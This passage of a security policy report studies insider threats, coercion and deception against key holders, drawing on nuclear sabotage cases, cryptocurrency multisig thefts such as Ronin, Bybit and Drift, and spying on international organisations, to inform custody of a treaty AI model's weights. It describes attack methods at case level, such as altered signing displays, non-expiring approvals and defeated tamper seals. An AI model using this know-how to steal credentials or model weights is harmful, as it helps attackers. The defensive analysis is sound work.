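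Investigators inferred that an insider had done it deliberately, because outsiders could not easily reach the valve and an accident was implausible. They never established who did it or why, and no court has convicted anyone. After the sabotage, the operator added cameras and required people to enter certain areas in pairs. Bunn and Sagan, writing shortly before the sabotage, noted that many known attacks by insiders seemed meant to send a message to management, which is one possible motive here.

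The inquiry also drew attention to Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor's technician who had passed a background check and worked in sensitive parts of Doel. He left in 2012, well before the sabotage, to fight in Syria, where he was killed. Nobody has shown a connection between him and the sabotage, but his case shows how quickly a background check can go out of date.

On 30 November 2015, Belgian police investigating the Paris attacks searched a suspect's family home and found about ten hours of hidden-camera video showing a senior official of the nuclear research centre at Mol coming and going from home. The centre holds highly enriched uranium and other radioactive material. Belgian authorities suspected that the group might have planned to kidnap the official or a relative to obtain radioactive material, perhaps for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread contamination. They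 never established what the group wanted or whether it had done more than watch the official, and it is doubtful that one official could have handed over much material.

A reliability program would not have flagged the official, because such programs monitor staff and the suspicious behaviour was by other people, across the street from him. Police found the video by luck during an unrelated search. A custodian would need agreements with the police in each holder's country to learn of such a discovery the same day, so that it could suspend the holder's share and move the holder's family.

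### Lessons from insider cases, and the international guidance

In their guide, Bunn and Sagan set out ten lessons, each warning against a common assumption. They argue that insiders are probably the most serious threat to nuclear security. Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

They first warn against trusting a group just because it is elite. After Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, because moving them would have damaged her claim to be secular. Two of the bodyguards killed her that October. An international custodian would face a similar choice if two member states went to war, since suspending one country's staff would look like taking sides.

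Background checks cannot rule out insider theft. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. Bunn and Sagan use the Northern Bank robbery to argue that no screening or monitoring can stop people from acting to protect their families. They conclude that a site needs measures against insider theft even when its managers trust everyone.

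Managers also underestimate conspiracies. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most called a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the database that Bunn and Sagan use. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. These cases are a further reason to doubt the independence assumed in the six-of-nine figures.

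People trust single security devices more than they should. In one study, researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal they tried, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware shop, without leaving signs that the normal inspections would catch. The root key's custodians also use tamper-evident bags, so an intact bag is weaker evidence against tampering than it appears.

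Insiders learn where an organisation's defences are weak. Bunn visited a Russian institute where, every Thursday, staff switched off the more sensitive of the two radiation detectors outside the vault because the building next door set it off. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. A custodian would therefore have to monitor its own security staff most closely.

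Organisations also break their own rules when they have an incentive to. At Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, the guard contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for excellent results in mock attacks. Its managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target. A custodian that tested its key holders with fake bribes or threats would get meaningful results only if someone outside its management ran the tests.

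Bunn and Sagan are more optimistic about disgruntlement. In the computer sabotage research, 92% of attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan argue that complaint procedures and better management are cheap. These measures would probably help with resentful employees but not with coerced ones.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and security, published guidance on insiders in 2008 and revised it in 2020. The 2008 guide describes an insider as someone with authorised access who commits or attempts a malicious act. It separates preventive measures, such as screening and limiting access, from protective ones, which detect, delay and respond to an act already under way.

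Bunn and Sagan object that people without malicious intent can do great harm. They cite Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist who probably mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, apparently to revive interest in biodefence rather than to kill. The definition also fits coerced people badly, although the guidance recognises coercion as a possible motive. A manager who takes "adversary" literally will look for bad character, which the two keyholders in Belfast did not have.

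Their last lesson is to prepare for failure as well as to prevent it. Before the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japanese officials had discouraged a nuclear drill based on an earthquake for fear of alarming residents, so the local government practised for heavy snow instead. Stolen nuclear material is hard to find, so the United States has pressed other countries to ship it in forms that need chemical processing before use in a bomb. Locking a model to certain chips, as Scher and Thiergart describe, would similarly make a stolen model harder to use.

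### Recent changes

The program has moved towards simpler procedures and more reliance on commanders' judgement. In 2012 it covered 12,000 airmen and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at the bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. In 2013 a Defense Science Board task force found it "mired in bureaucratic excesses", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force rewrote its manual in 2014, dropped the extra rules that individual bases had added, and clarified the medical standards. The officer in charge told airmen to report whenever they were in doubt, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program*.

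The 2015 manual lets each service write separate reliability rules for guards, as long as those rules meet the same basic standards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) gave the overall policy its current name. The latest Air Force revision, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), is meant to let commanders decide more efficiently who is fit for duty. It also requires a drug test every calendar year for certified military personnel and for those who carry arms.

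In 1991 Abrams asked for more formal checks, including a physician's examination for every candidate and standard psychological tests. The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the warheads, came closer to this with its *Human Reliability Program*. The program continuously evaluates people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials and facilities, and requires a yearly medical assessment with a psychological evaluation. A custodian with 40 staff could afford such assessments. It could not rely on managers' judgement as much as the military relies on commanders', because few of its managers would see the key holders from day to day.

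## Cryptocurrency signers: thresholds tested by deception, bribery and kidnapping

Companies that hold cryptocurrency often secure it with the same k-of-n rule that would protect a shared treaty model key. The keys control billions of dollars, and thieves working for a state have attacked them for years. In the largest thefts, the companies have not reported that any key holder took a bribe or acted under threat. The thieves mostly succeeded by deceiving people.

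### How the wallets work

A cryptocurrency records who owns what on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. An owner moves money by signing a transfer with a private key, and the network accepts any transfer with a valid signature. A multi-signature wallet requires signatures from k of n separate keys.

Other companies divide signing among several key shares, which may require separate human approvals, as The Block's *MPC Wallet* explains. That design is closer to a treaty key split into shares, but it can make a theft harder to investigate, because it usually produces a single signature that doesn't show who took part, while a multi-signature wallet leaves a signature for each key used. A custodian that split its key would need its own tamper-proof log of who approved what.

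The holders of a multi-signature wallet can often change its rules as well as spend from it. They can vote to replace a signer, lower the threshold or remove a waiting period, so a thief may gain more from one approved rule change than from one approved payment.

### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Players of the online game Axie Infinity moved money in and out of it through a service called the Ronin bridge. Nine computers, called validators, each held a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. On 23 March 2022 thieves used five valid signatures to take cryptocurrency that Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity's Ronin Network* (2022) valued at about $625 million.

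Sky Mavis, the Vietnamese company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. The thieves deceived one of its employees and used that access to take control of all four, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it during a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission, so whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain the DAO's signature.

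The table again assumes a 5% risk for each independent party. It counts Sky Mavis as one party holding four keys, and each of the other five validators as a separate party.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets enough signatures |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9, nine independent holders | 3.3 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 9, one company runs four | 1.1% |
| 5 of 9, the same company can also obtain a fifth signature | 5% |
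| 8 of 9, one company runs four | 1.5 in a million |

The forgotten permission increased the risk, but even without it the risk would have been more than 300 times as high as the 5-of-9 rule implied. Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five signatures because some validators kept falling behind or getting stuck, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which meant that any two holders could block withdrawals and Sky Mavis could do so alone.

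The same notice names the small number of validators as the root cause, and Sky Mavis planned to expand from nine to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if different people control the new ones, because the same intruder would have compromised a hundred validators run from one company's network.

Nine governments holding key shares could lose their independence in similar ways. They might all buy their hardware security modules from one supplier, or a government might ask an ally to store its share during a war and then leave it there. Counting the listed holders would reveal neither problem. An auditor would have to check who could use each share without the named holder's help, and check again after every temporary arrangement.

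Sky Mavis had no system for detecting large withdrawals, so it learned of the theft six days later, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Customers would not notice if thieves copied an AI model.

### Bybit: signers who approved something else

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. On 21 February 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer from that wallet. Thirty minutes later his chief financial officer called to say all the ether was gone, according to NZ Herald's *A $2.6 billion hack* (2025). The loss was about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

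Several people had to sign, and they used their own keys. Their screens displayed a legitimate transfer, but the message they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet and handed it to the thieves. CoinGeek's *Crypto's largest heist part 1* quotes a post by Zhou confirming this. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the thieves compromised a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the display that all the signers trusted, rather than breaking into each signer's device.

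Unlike the insiders in the earlier cases, a deceived signer doesn't know he is helping an attacker. Walker knew he was betraying the Navy and the Belfast keyholders knew they were helping robbers, but Zhou thought he was doing his job. Vetting, financial checks and polygraphs are meant to detect disloyalty or pressure, and Zhou was neither disloyal nor under pressure. A duress signal wouldn't have helped either, because he had no reason to use one.

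A higher threshold would have helped very little. If every signer reads the request through the same software, an attacker who alters that software can deceive six signers as easily as three. The risk is then roughly the chance that someone compromises the software's supplier, whatever the threshold. Michael Pearl of the security firm Cyvers, quoted by Index.vn on the Bybit and Drift thefts, also says the number of signers is not the core issue.

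Zhou said Bybit had noticed three or four months earlier that Safe's software was not fully compatible with another of Bybit's security services, and that the company should have moved away from Safe. Charles Guillemet, an executive at the security company Ledger, told the same newspaper that Safe's software suited hobbyists better than exchanges holding billions. Ledger sells a competing product for companies, but Zhou's admission supports Guillemet's criticism.

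A key holder in a treaty could be deceived in the same way. The screen might show a request for a two-hour safety test while the message being signed authorised an export of the weights or a new list of holders. Each holder could read the request on equipment from a different supplier and compare it with the others over a separate channel, as the root key's operator does when it confirms Verisign's request by telephone. This would take a few minutes per session, which is a small burden if sessions are rare.

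### Drift: six months of friendly meetings

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost between $285 million and $295 million on 1 April 2026. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could use the platform's most powerful functions.

In autumn 2025 a group approached Drift's staff at a large industry conference and introduced themselves as a trading firm. According to a statement by Drift (2026), they knew the technology, had verifiable professional backgrounds, and sought out particular contributors at conferences in several countries over the next six months. They set up a group chat on the first day. They joined working sessions, asked detailed questions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the platform. They also shared links to software they said they were building, as real trading firms do.

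Drift thinks one contributor may have been compromised by copying the group's code and another by installing its supposed wallet app. When the theft happened, the group's chats and malicious software vanished. The people who attended the meetings were not North Korean, and Drift believes they were intermediaries. Drift (2026) reported in June that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

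The approach resembled the slow cultivation that intelligence services use to recruit a source, except that Drift's contributors were never asked to do anything they knew to be wrong. An officer cultivating a source eventually has to make such a request, which the source can refuse or report. If a custodian had told its staff to report recruitment attempts, people in the contributors' position would have reported nothing, because they thought they were dealing with a customer.

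The thieves then got two council members to approve transactions in advance without understanding what the transactions would do. An ordinary Solana transaction expires after about 90 seconds, but the thieves used a kind that stays valid indefinitely, as Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) explains. This let them collect approvals one at a time and use them together later. Once they controlled the platform, they posted their own invented token as collateral and withdrew real assets.

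Shortly before the theft, Drift replaced four of its five signers and lowered its approval threshold from three to two, according to *Drift Protocol* on the trade blog Rekt. If each signer has an independent 5% risk of being compromised, the lower threshold raises the chance that enough of them are compromised about 20-fold, from 0.12% to 2.3%. The thieves obtained an approval from one of the new signers within days. Replacing key holders does not help much if the new ones inherit the old ones' business contacts.

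The same reorganisation removed a waiting period that TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, called the platform's "last line of defense" (The Hacker News, 2026). *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) describes 31 transactions that emptied the platform within minutes.

Delay probably works better against deception than against kidnapping. Someone whose child is a hostage has the same reason to cooperate a week later, whereas deceived signers will usually cancel the request as soon as they learn what it contains. Against deception, a day might be long enough, but only if someone uses it to read the request carefully.

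Drift's recovery plan restores the delay for sensitive operations, with alerts, and gives each signer a device used only for signing. Drift (2026) says it has also removed approvals that never expire. A treaty custodian could go further by making every approval name a model, a purpose and an hour, so that an approval collected in January could not be used in February. It could also require more holders and a longer wait to change the rules than to run a session, since the attackers at both Bybit and Drift succeeded by getting a change of control approved.

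### Binance: a system that signs by itself

The largest theft so far involved no vote by key holders. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. They drained its "hot" wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw at any time. Software checks each withdrawal against the company's policies and then signs it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) points out that anyone who controls that software doesn't need to steal a key. TRM Labs concluded that the exchange's own system had signed the thieves' withdrawals.

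Binance traces the attack to June, when an engineer who worked on its wallets installed a doctored program. Its security staff noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but the intruders had already learned his job and who his colleagues were. In September they used a fake recruitment process to get another employee to download a "coding assignment" that infected his work computer. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that in October they used his computer and one of the company's AI tools to take over the devices of two more engineers, one of whom had permission to install software where the signing took place.

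Binance says it responded correctly to the June attack, but the intruders still knew whom to target next. A custodian that catches an attempt on one key holder should assume that the attackers have learned the names and habits of the others.

With a treaty model in daily use, holders on four continents would tire of approving every session, which would create pressure to automate approvals as Binance did. If the holders approved a policy once and let a server apply it, the server would in effect become the only holder.

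Binance's partners froze close to $3 billion of the stolen money within a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026), and the exchange promised to cover the rest. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group it had blamed for the Bybit theft. But President Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reported, and Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a political provocation. Treaty members who wanted to punish a theft would first have to agree on who committed it, and one of them might be a suspect.

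### Coinbase: bribing people who hold no keys

In May 2025 the American exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support workers to copy customers' records. The breach affected 69,461 people, less than 1% of the customers who traded in a typical month. The records included names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. The workers had no access to passwords, private keys or customers' money.

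The criminals wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It dismissed the workers, promised to repay customers who had been tricked, and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

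Coinbase had already caught and dismissed individual workers for looking at records they had no reason to open. Each case alone would have looked like ordinary misconduct, and Coinbase concluded that they belonged to a single campaign only after the ransom demand arrived. An international custodian might find such a pattern harder to see if the workers worked for contractors in different countries and each contractor handled its own disciplinary cases.

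Signers are few, well paid and closely watched, and one who refuses a bribe may report it. Support workers are more numerous and earn far less. Their equivalents at a treaty custodian would be the people who book the key holders' travel, repair their computers or run the payroll. None of them could decrypt a model, but they could give an attacker the key holders' addresses, flight times and children's names.

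### Kidnapping and the count of attacks

David Balland co-founded Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. On 21 January 2025 kidnappers took him and his partner from their home in central France. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded about €10 million in cryptocurrency from another Ledger co-founder. Police freed Balland the next day and found his partner a day later, tied up in the boot of a car. Some of the ransom had been paid, but the authorities froze most of it.

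Balland's kidnappers used him to make someone else pay rather than asking him to open a wallet, so a rule preventing any holder from acting alone would not have protected him. Kidnappers of a treaty key holder could likewise send their demand to the other holders or to the holder's government, and ask for votes instead of money.

Other gangs went after relatives. In May 2025 kidnappers in Paris seized the father of a man who had grown rich from cryptocurrency and cut off one of the father's fingers. Later that month attackers tried to drag the daughter of another company's chief executive into a van in daylight, but passers-by helped drive them off.

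Jameson Lopp, a Bitcoin security engineer, keeps a public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders that goes back to 2014. The security firm CertiK counted 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, which it described as a 75% rise, implying about 41 in 2024. France had 19, more than any other country. Attacks have continued in 2026. In February, three masked men entered the wrong apartment before going to the home of the head of Binance's French business. He was out, and they left with two telephones, according to *Security Concerns Rise Following Attempted Break-in at Binance France CEO's Residence* (Miller, 2026).

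If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap as wide as the one between 41 and 72 would appear by chance in only about one in 200 pairs of years. But this assumes that the attacks are independent, and one gang can carry out several. The counts also depend on press and police reports, which have probably become more thorough as the subject attracted attention. Many victims never report an attack, because they fear another one or don't want to explain their wealth.

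The figures are of little use for estimating the risk to a treaty key holder. They mix kidnappings of executives with robberies of people who met a stranger to sell coins. Nobody knows how many people hold enough cryptocurrency to be worth attacking, so no one can calculate a rate per person. The attacks show that criminals will use torture to get a digital key, but most victims could move their money alone, so the attacks barely test whether a well-known k-of-n rule would deter criminals.

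### Should the holders be named?

Gangs can find Balland, or the head of Binance in France, because company founders and executives are public figures. A published list of treaty key holders, like the one for the internet's root key, would expose people who had no public profile before their appointment.

Publishing the holders' identities also makes custody accountable. Outsiders could have judged Ronin's 5-of-9 rule properly only if they knew who ran each validator. If the holders were secret, a state could acquire a second share through a friendly company or a citizen with two passports. Member states would be unlikely to accept a system they could not check for this, and secrecy would most protect the holders who ought to be removed.

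A custodian can publish the facts that make it accountable and withhold those that would help a kidnapper. It could publish the threshold, the number of holders, the body that appointed each one and every change to the rules. It could give the holders' names only to member states, which could object to them. The French government took a smaller step in August 2025, when it allowed company directors to have their home addresses hidden in the public companies register.

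Keeping the holders' names secret would protect them mainly from criminals. An intelligence service could probably work out the names from travel records or buy them from a clerk, and a hostile member state would have received the list. The list could also leak. The names and postal addresses of about 270,000 Ledger customers leaked in 2020, and Coinbase's customer records leaked in 2025 through its customer support agents. If a name leaks, the custodian can replace the holder's share, but the former holder may still be in danger from a gang that doesn't know or believe that the share has been replaced. Balland had reportedly left Ledger several years before he was kidnapped.

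## Treaty inspectors, the International Criminal Court and Euroclear: international staff as targets of states

Governments have spied on, threatened and sanctioned the staff of international organisations to learn what inspectors knew, stop a prosecution or recover frozen assets, whereas the gangs that attacked cryptocurrency holders wanted money. These organisations resemble a treaty custodian more closely than a bank or an army does, because their staff come from many countries and the governments that oversee the organisations sometimes have reasons to attack them.

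### What sets international staff apart

The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, including their own. It also requires the UN to recruit from as many parts of the world as it can, and other international bodies have similar rules. These organisations therefore employ people from countries that spy on one another, and they have few ways to check which staff are loyal to them.

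An international organisation cannot search police, tax and credit records, as a government agency can when it vets its own citizens. It can check degrees and references, but otherwise depends mostly on the applicant's home government, which may use the checks for its own purposes. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN, mainly to find communists. The programme ended only after a federal court ruled against it in 1986. A treaty custodian needs staff who would refuse improper orders from their own governments, but if it let each state vet its own citizens, it would get staff whom those governments trusted.

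States can also arrest international staff who return home. In August 1979 Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish secretary at the UN, stopped in Warsaw on her way to a new post in Mongolia. Polish police arrested her, a court sentenced her to seven years for spying, and the UN's protests did not free her. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, and a vice-minister in the Chinese government when he flew from France to China in September 2018. China then announced that it was investigating him, and Interpol accepted his resignation. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to 13 and a half years for bribery. His wife says the case was political, and nobody has shown that China wanted anything from him as Interpol's president. Even so, China was able to remove the head of an international body once he returned. A custodian could advise its key holders not to go home,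 but any parents living there would still be within the state's reach.

International organisations usually have security officers but no intelligence service to discover who is targeting their staff. They depend on the host state, the country where they are based, for warnings and police protection. The host also largely determines how well legal immunity protects their staff. Most UN officials are immune only for what they say and do in their official work, and many countries give less immunity to their own citizens who work for the UN. This immunity protects a key holder from a lawsuit over an official decision, but it doesn't prevent the host state's police from arresting her for drunk driving, or a third country from refusing her a visa.

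### American intelligence in the UN inspection teams in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. According to The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, it had no spies or satellites and had to rely on governments for intelligence. Governments also lent it many of its inspectors and kept paying them.

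In February 1996 an UNSCOM team began listening to the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that hid the weapons. UN officials wanted to learn how Iraq kept anticipating their inspections, and suspected Iraqi officials assigned to the UN of reporting the inspectors' movements, according to a Boston Globe report republished by Global Policy Forum. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners, and inspectors carried them around the country in backpacks, Time reported. In 1998 the United States took control of the eavesdropping. The same Iraqi units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to the United States, which wanted to overthrow him.

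The Clinton administration acknowledged this operation and said it was meant to help UNSCOM. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that the United States had also run a second operation for three years and kept it secret from UNSCOM (Gellman, 1999). American technicians who installed the commission's equipment hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation collected information unrelated to the commission's task of finding banned weapons.

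Gellman's evidence for the second operation consists of accounts from government employees he did not name and documents he saw. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept the commission uninformed. An article on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1999) alleges that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies, but much less evidence has been published for this claim.

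The reports damaged UNSCOM, which had already left Iraq before the American and British air strikes of December 1998. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it now appeared that some had. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN and drew UN salaries. When UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived in Baghdad in 2002, its head, Hans Blix, told Reuters that he could not rule out spies on his team but would order any to leave it, in remarks collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

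Changing who pays the staff removes one channel of influence, but it would not have exposed the antennas. To find them, UNSCOM would have had to take its own equipment apart, and the people best able to do that were the Americans who had installed it. A custodian would have the same problem if its hardware security modules came from one member state and were maintained by that state's engineers. It could ask technicians from a rival state to inspect each device before use and after every repair.

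### The Russian team outside the chemical weapons body

In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. On 13 April Dutch military intelligence, with help from British intelligence, stopped four officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, next to the OPCW's offices. The officers had parked a hired car there with an antenna in the boot. They were preparing to break into the organisation's networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), which reprints the Dutch ministry's announcement.

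The equipment was designed to intercept the Wi-Fi logins of people inside the building, so the officers did not need any employee to cooperate. An American indictment of the four and three colleagues, published that October, says that the GRU sent such teams abroad when hacking from Russia had failed or not given it enough access. A custodian that keeps its systems off the internet would therefore give attackers a reason to come to the building in person.

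The Dutch put the four men, who had diplomatic passports, on a flight home the same day but did not make the case public until October. Officials then displayed the equipment, the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi ride from a GRU building to a Moscow airport. No court has tested this evidence, because the accused have never stood trial. DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reported that Moscow denied all the accusations. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later called the men's trip routine, which is hard to believe given the physical evidence.

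Ank Bijleveld, the Dutch defence minister, said in remarks published by the US Department of Justice that the Netherlands, as host country, was responsible for protecting the OPCW. The OPCW played a smaller part in its own protection. It said it had noticed more hostile activity on its networks since the beginning of 2018 and had taken countermeasures.

Russia remained a member of the OPCW after apparently trying to hack it, and for five years it kept its seat on the Executive Council, which supervises the organisation. It lost the seat in an election in November 2023. Treaty bodies have good reasons to keep such members, since inspections work only in countries that take part. But members' delegates normally see budgets, staffing plans and security reports. A custodian of AI model keys would therefore have to keep the details of its defences from its own governing board, which would have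 to fund them without seeing those details.

### Threats against the head of the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 31 May 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported on Iran's nuclear programme, and in June Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran accused Grossi of helping to bring about the attacks.

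*Kayhan*, a hardline newspaper close to Iran's supreme leader, called Grossi an Israeli agent and said Iran should try him and sentence him to death if he entered the country. Ali Larijani, who became secretary of Iran's national security council that August, said Iran would "deal with Grossi" after the war, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Iranian officials did not publicly endorse the article, according to a BBC report on bbc.bm, and Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that the agency's staff were in any danger. France, Germany and the United Kingdom condemned the threats on 30 June in a joint statement, published by the French Foreign Ministry as *Iran* (2025).

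In August Austria assigned Grossi a team from Cobra, the police unit that handles hostage rescues and guards the Austrian president, according to PBS's *IAEA chief gets special police protection over threats as deadline approaches*. Kurdistan24's *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Chief Gets Security Detail After Iran Threat* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Austrian intelligence had received information about a specific threat from Iran. The agency confirmed that Austria had provided the unit but did not confirm the source of the threat, according to The Republic's *IAEA chief gets special police protection over threats as deadline approaches*. Larijani's remark and the article are on record, but the evidence of an actual plot comes from anonymous officials.

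This was a good outcome for Grossi, but he was one well-known man living in the host state. The agency has about 2,500 staff, and its inspectors work inside the countries they are checking. In October 2019 Iran stopped an inspector at its Natanz enrichment plant, saying she had set off an explosives alarm. It took her travel documents and delayed her departure. The agency rejected Iran's account and said it was unacceptable to prevent an inspector from leaving. After the 2025 bombing the agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran, and a few began to return only in late August.

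An inspected country can also shape the inspectorate without threatening anyone. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors, who made up about a third of the core group, according to Grossi. He protested but could not overrule the decision. Member states would want a similar veto over a custodian's key holders, for the legitimate purpose of keeping out other countries' spies. But a state with unlimited vetoes could reject the holders least likely to give in and keep the others. A treaty could allow each state, say, two objections a year and require a reason for any more.

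### The intern and the prosecutor at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, Russia, China or Israel. The court has no police of its own, and several governments have reasons to want its evidence or to stop its cases.

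In April 2022 a man with Brazilian papers in the name of Victor Muller Ferreira flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court, which had just begun investigating the war in Ukraine. The Dutch domestic intelligence service, the AIVD, identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer. AIVD (2022) says it reported him to the immigration service as a threat to national security, and the Netherlands refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil on the first flight. AFP reported in *Russian spy tried to penetrate war crimes court, say Dutch* that he had spent about 12 years building his cover.

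The man's Brazilian documents were genuine, although the person they described did not exist, and he had real degrees from universities in Dublin and Washington. A personnel office that checked his diplomas and telephoned his professors would have found nothing wrong. The International Criminal Court had accepted him, and it probably could not have discovered the truth by itself with a reasonable amount of checking. It was protected because the Dutch intelligence service, or an allied service, already knew who he was.

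Bellingcat's *The Brazilian Candidate* (2022) examined Sergey Cherkasov's false biography, which AIVD had published along with his real name. A Brazilian court convicted him of using false documents, so the false identity is proven. The United States charged him in 2023 with acting as a Russian agent, but he has not stood trial there. Russia asked Brazil to extradite him as a drug trafficker, which American investigators considered a pretext for getting him home.

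Even without a vote on any prosecution, an intern could have met analysts, learned who was unhappy or in debt, and perhaps reached the court's computers. The Tonbridge gang used an agency worker at the cash depot in much the same way. A custodian could do without interns, but it would still need translators, cooks and IT contractors. It could ask several states' intelligence services to check every name, since each knows of different spies. Any one service could then smear a candidate it disliked, so the custodian would have to insist on seeing some evidence.

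In May 2024 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Yossi Cohen, head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad from 2016 to 2021, had tried to stop the ICC's chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, from opening an investigation into alleged Israeli crimes in the Palestinian territories. Unnamed Israeli and ICC officials described increasingly threatening contacts between 2017 and 2021, which amounted to stalking, according to The Times of Israel's *Cohen was Netanyahu's 'unofficial messenger' to Bensouda*. An Israeli source quoted by The Jerusalem Post said Mossad wanted to compromise her or enlist her cooperation.

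Cohen was allegedly friendly at first and offered to look after her, but later warned her that the case could endanger her and her relatives, and showed her secretly taken photographs of her husband. Years earlier, in 2015, two unknown men came to her home in The Hague and handed her an envelope containing cash and an Israeli telephone number. The court told the Dutch authorities and installed cameras at the house. According to the sources, court officials could not identify the men but thought Israel was probably signalling that it knew where she lived.

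Israel's prime minister's office called the allegations false and unfounded. Bensouda declined to comment and Cohen did not respond. Opinio Juris' *Complementarity in the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2024) recounts that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz said it had been ready to publish the allegations in 2022 but security officials stopped it. This makes it less likely that someone invented the story after the court sought warrants against Israeli leaders in 2024, but no court has examined it. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes a complaint asking the Dutch authorities to investigate. The court could in principle prosecute such interference, since its founding treaty makes intimidating its officials an offence, but it would depend on governments to arrest the suspects.

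If the reports are accurate, the pressure failed. Bensouda told a small group of senior colleagues about the approaches and opened the investigation in March 2021. She was also unusually hard to pressure, because prosecutors expect threats, her office had officials she could tell, and her decision would be public and explained in writing. A key holder whose vote to approve a session is seen by nobody else would have less to lose by giving in.

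The court's computers have also been hacked. It disclosed an attack in September 2023, and a month later described it as targeted, sophisticated and aimed at espionage. It warned that it could not yet say whether its data were safe, and Dutch police began a criminal investigation. In late June 2025, shortly after a NATO summit in The Hague, the court detected and contained a second attack. It has not publicly said who carried out either one. For a custodian of model keys, the theft of personnel files could be nearly as harmful as the theft of key shares, because the files would list the key holders' relatives, addresses and medical problems.

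The Netherlands expelled the four GRU officers and the intern without trial, partly because its espionage laws at the time mostly covered state secrets. A Dutch law that took effect in May 2025 covers more kinds of spying for a foreign government. A state could be required to pass such a law before hosting a custodian, so that a captured spy faces years in prison rather than expulsion.

### Sanctions on the court's staff

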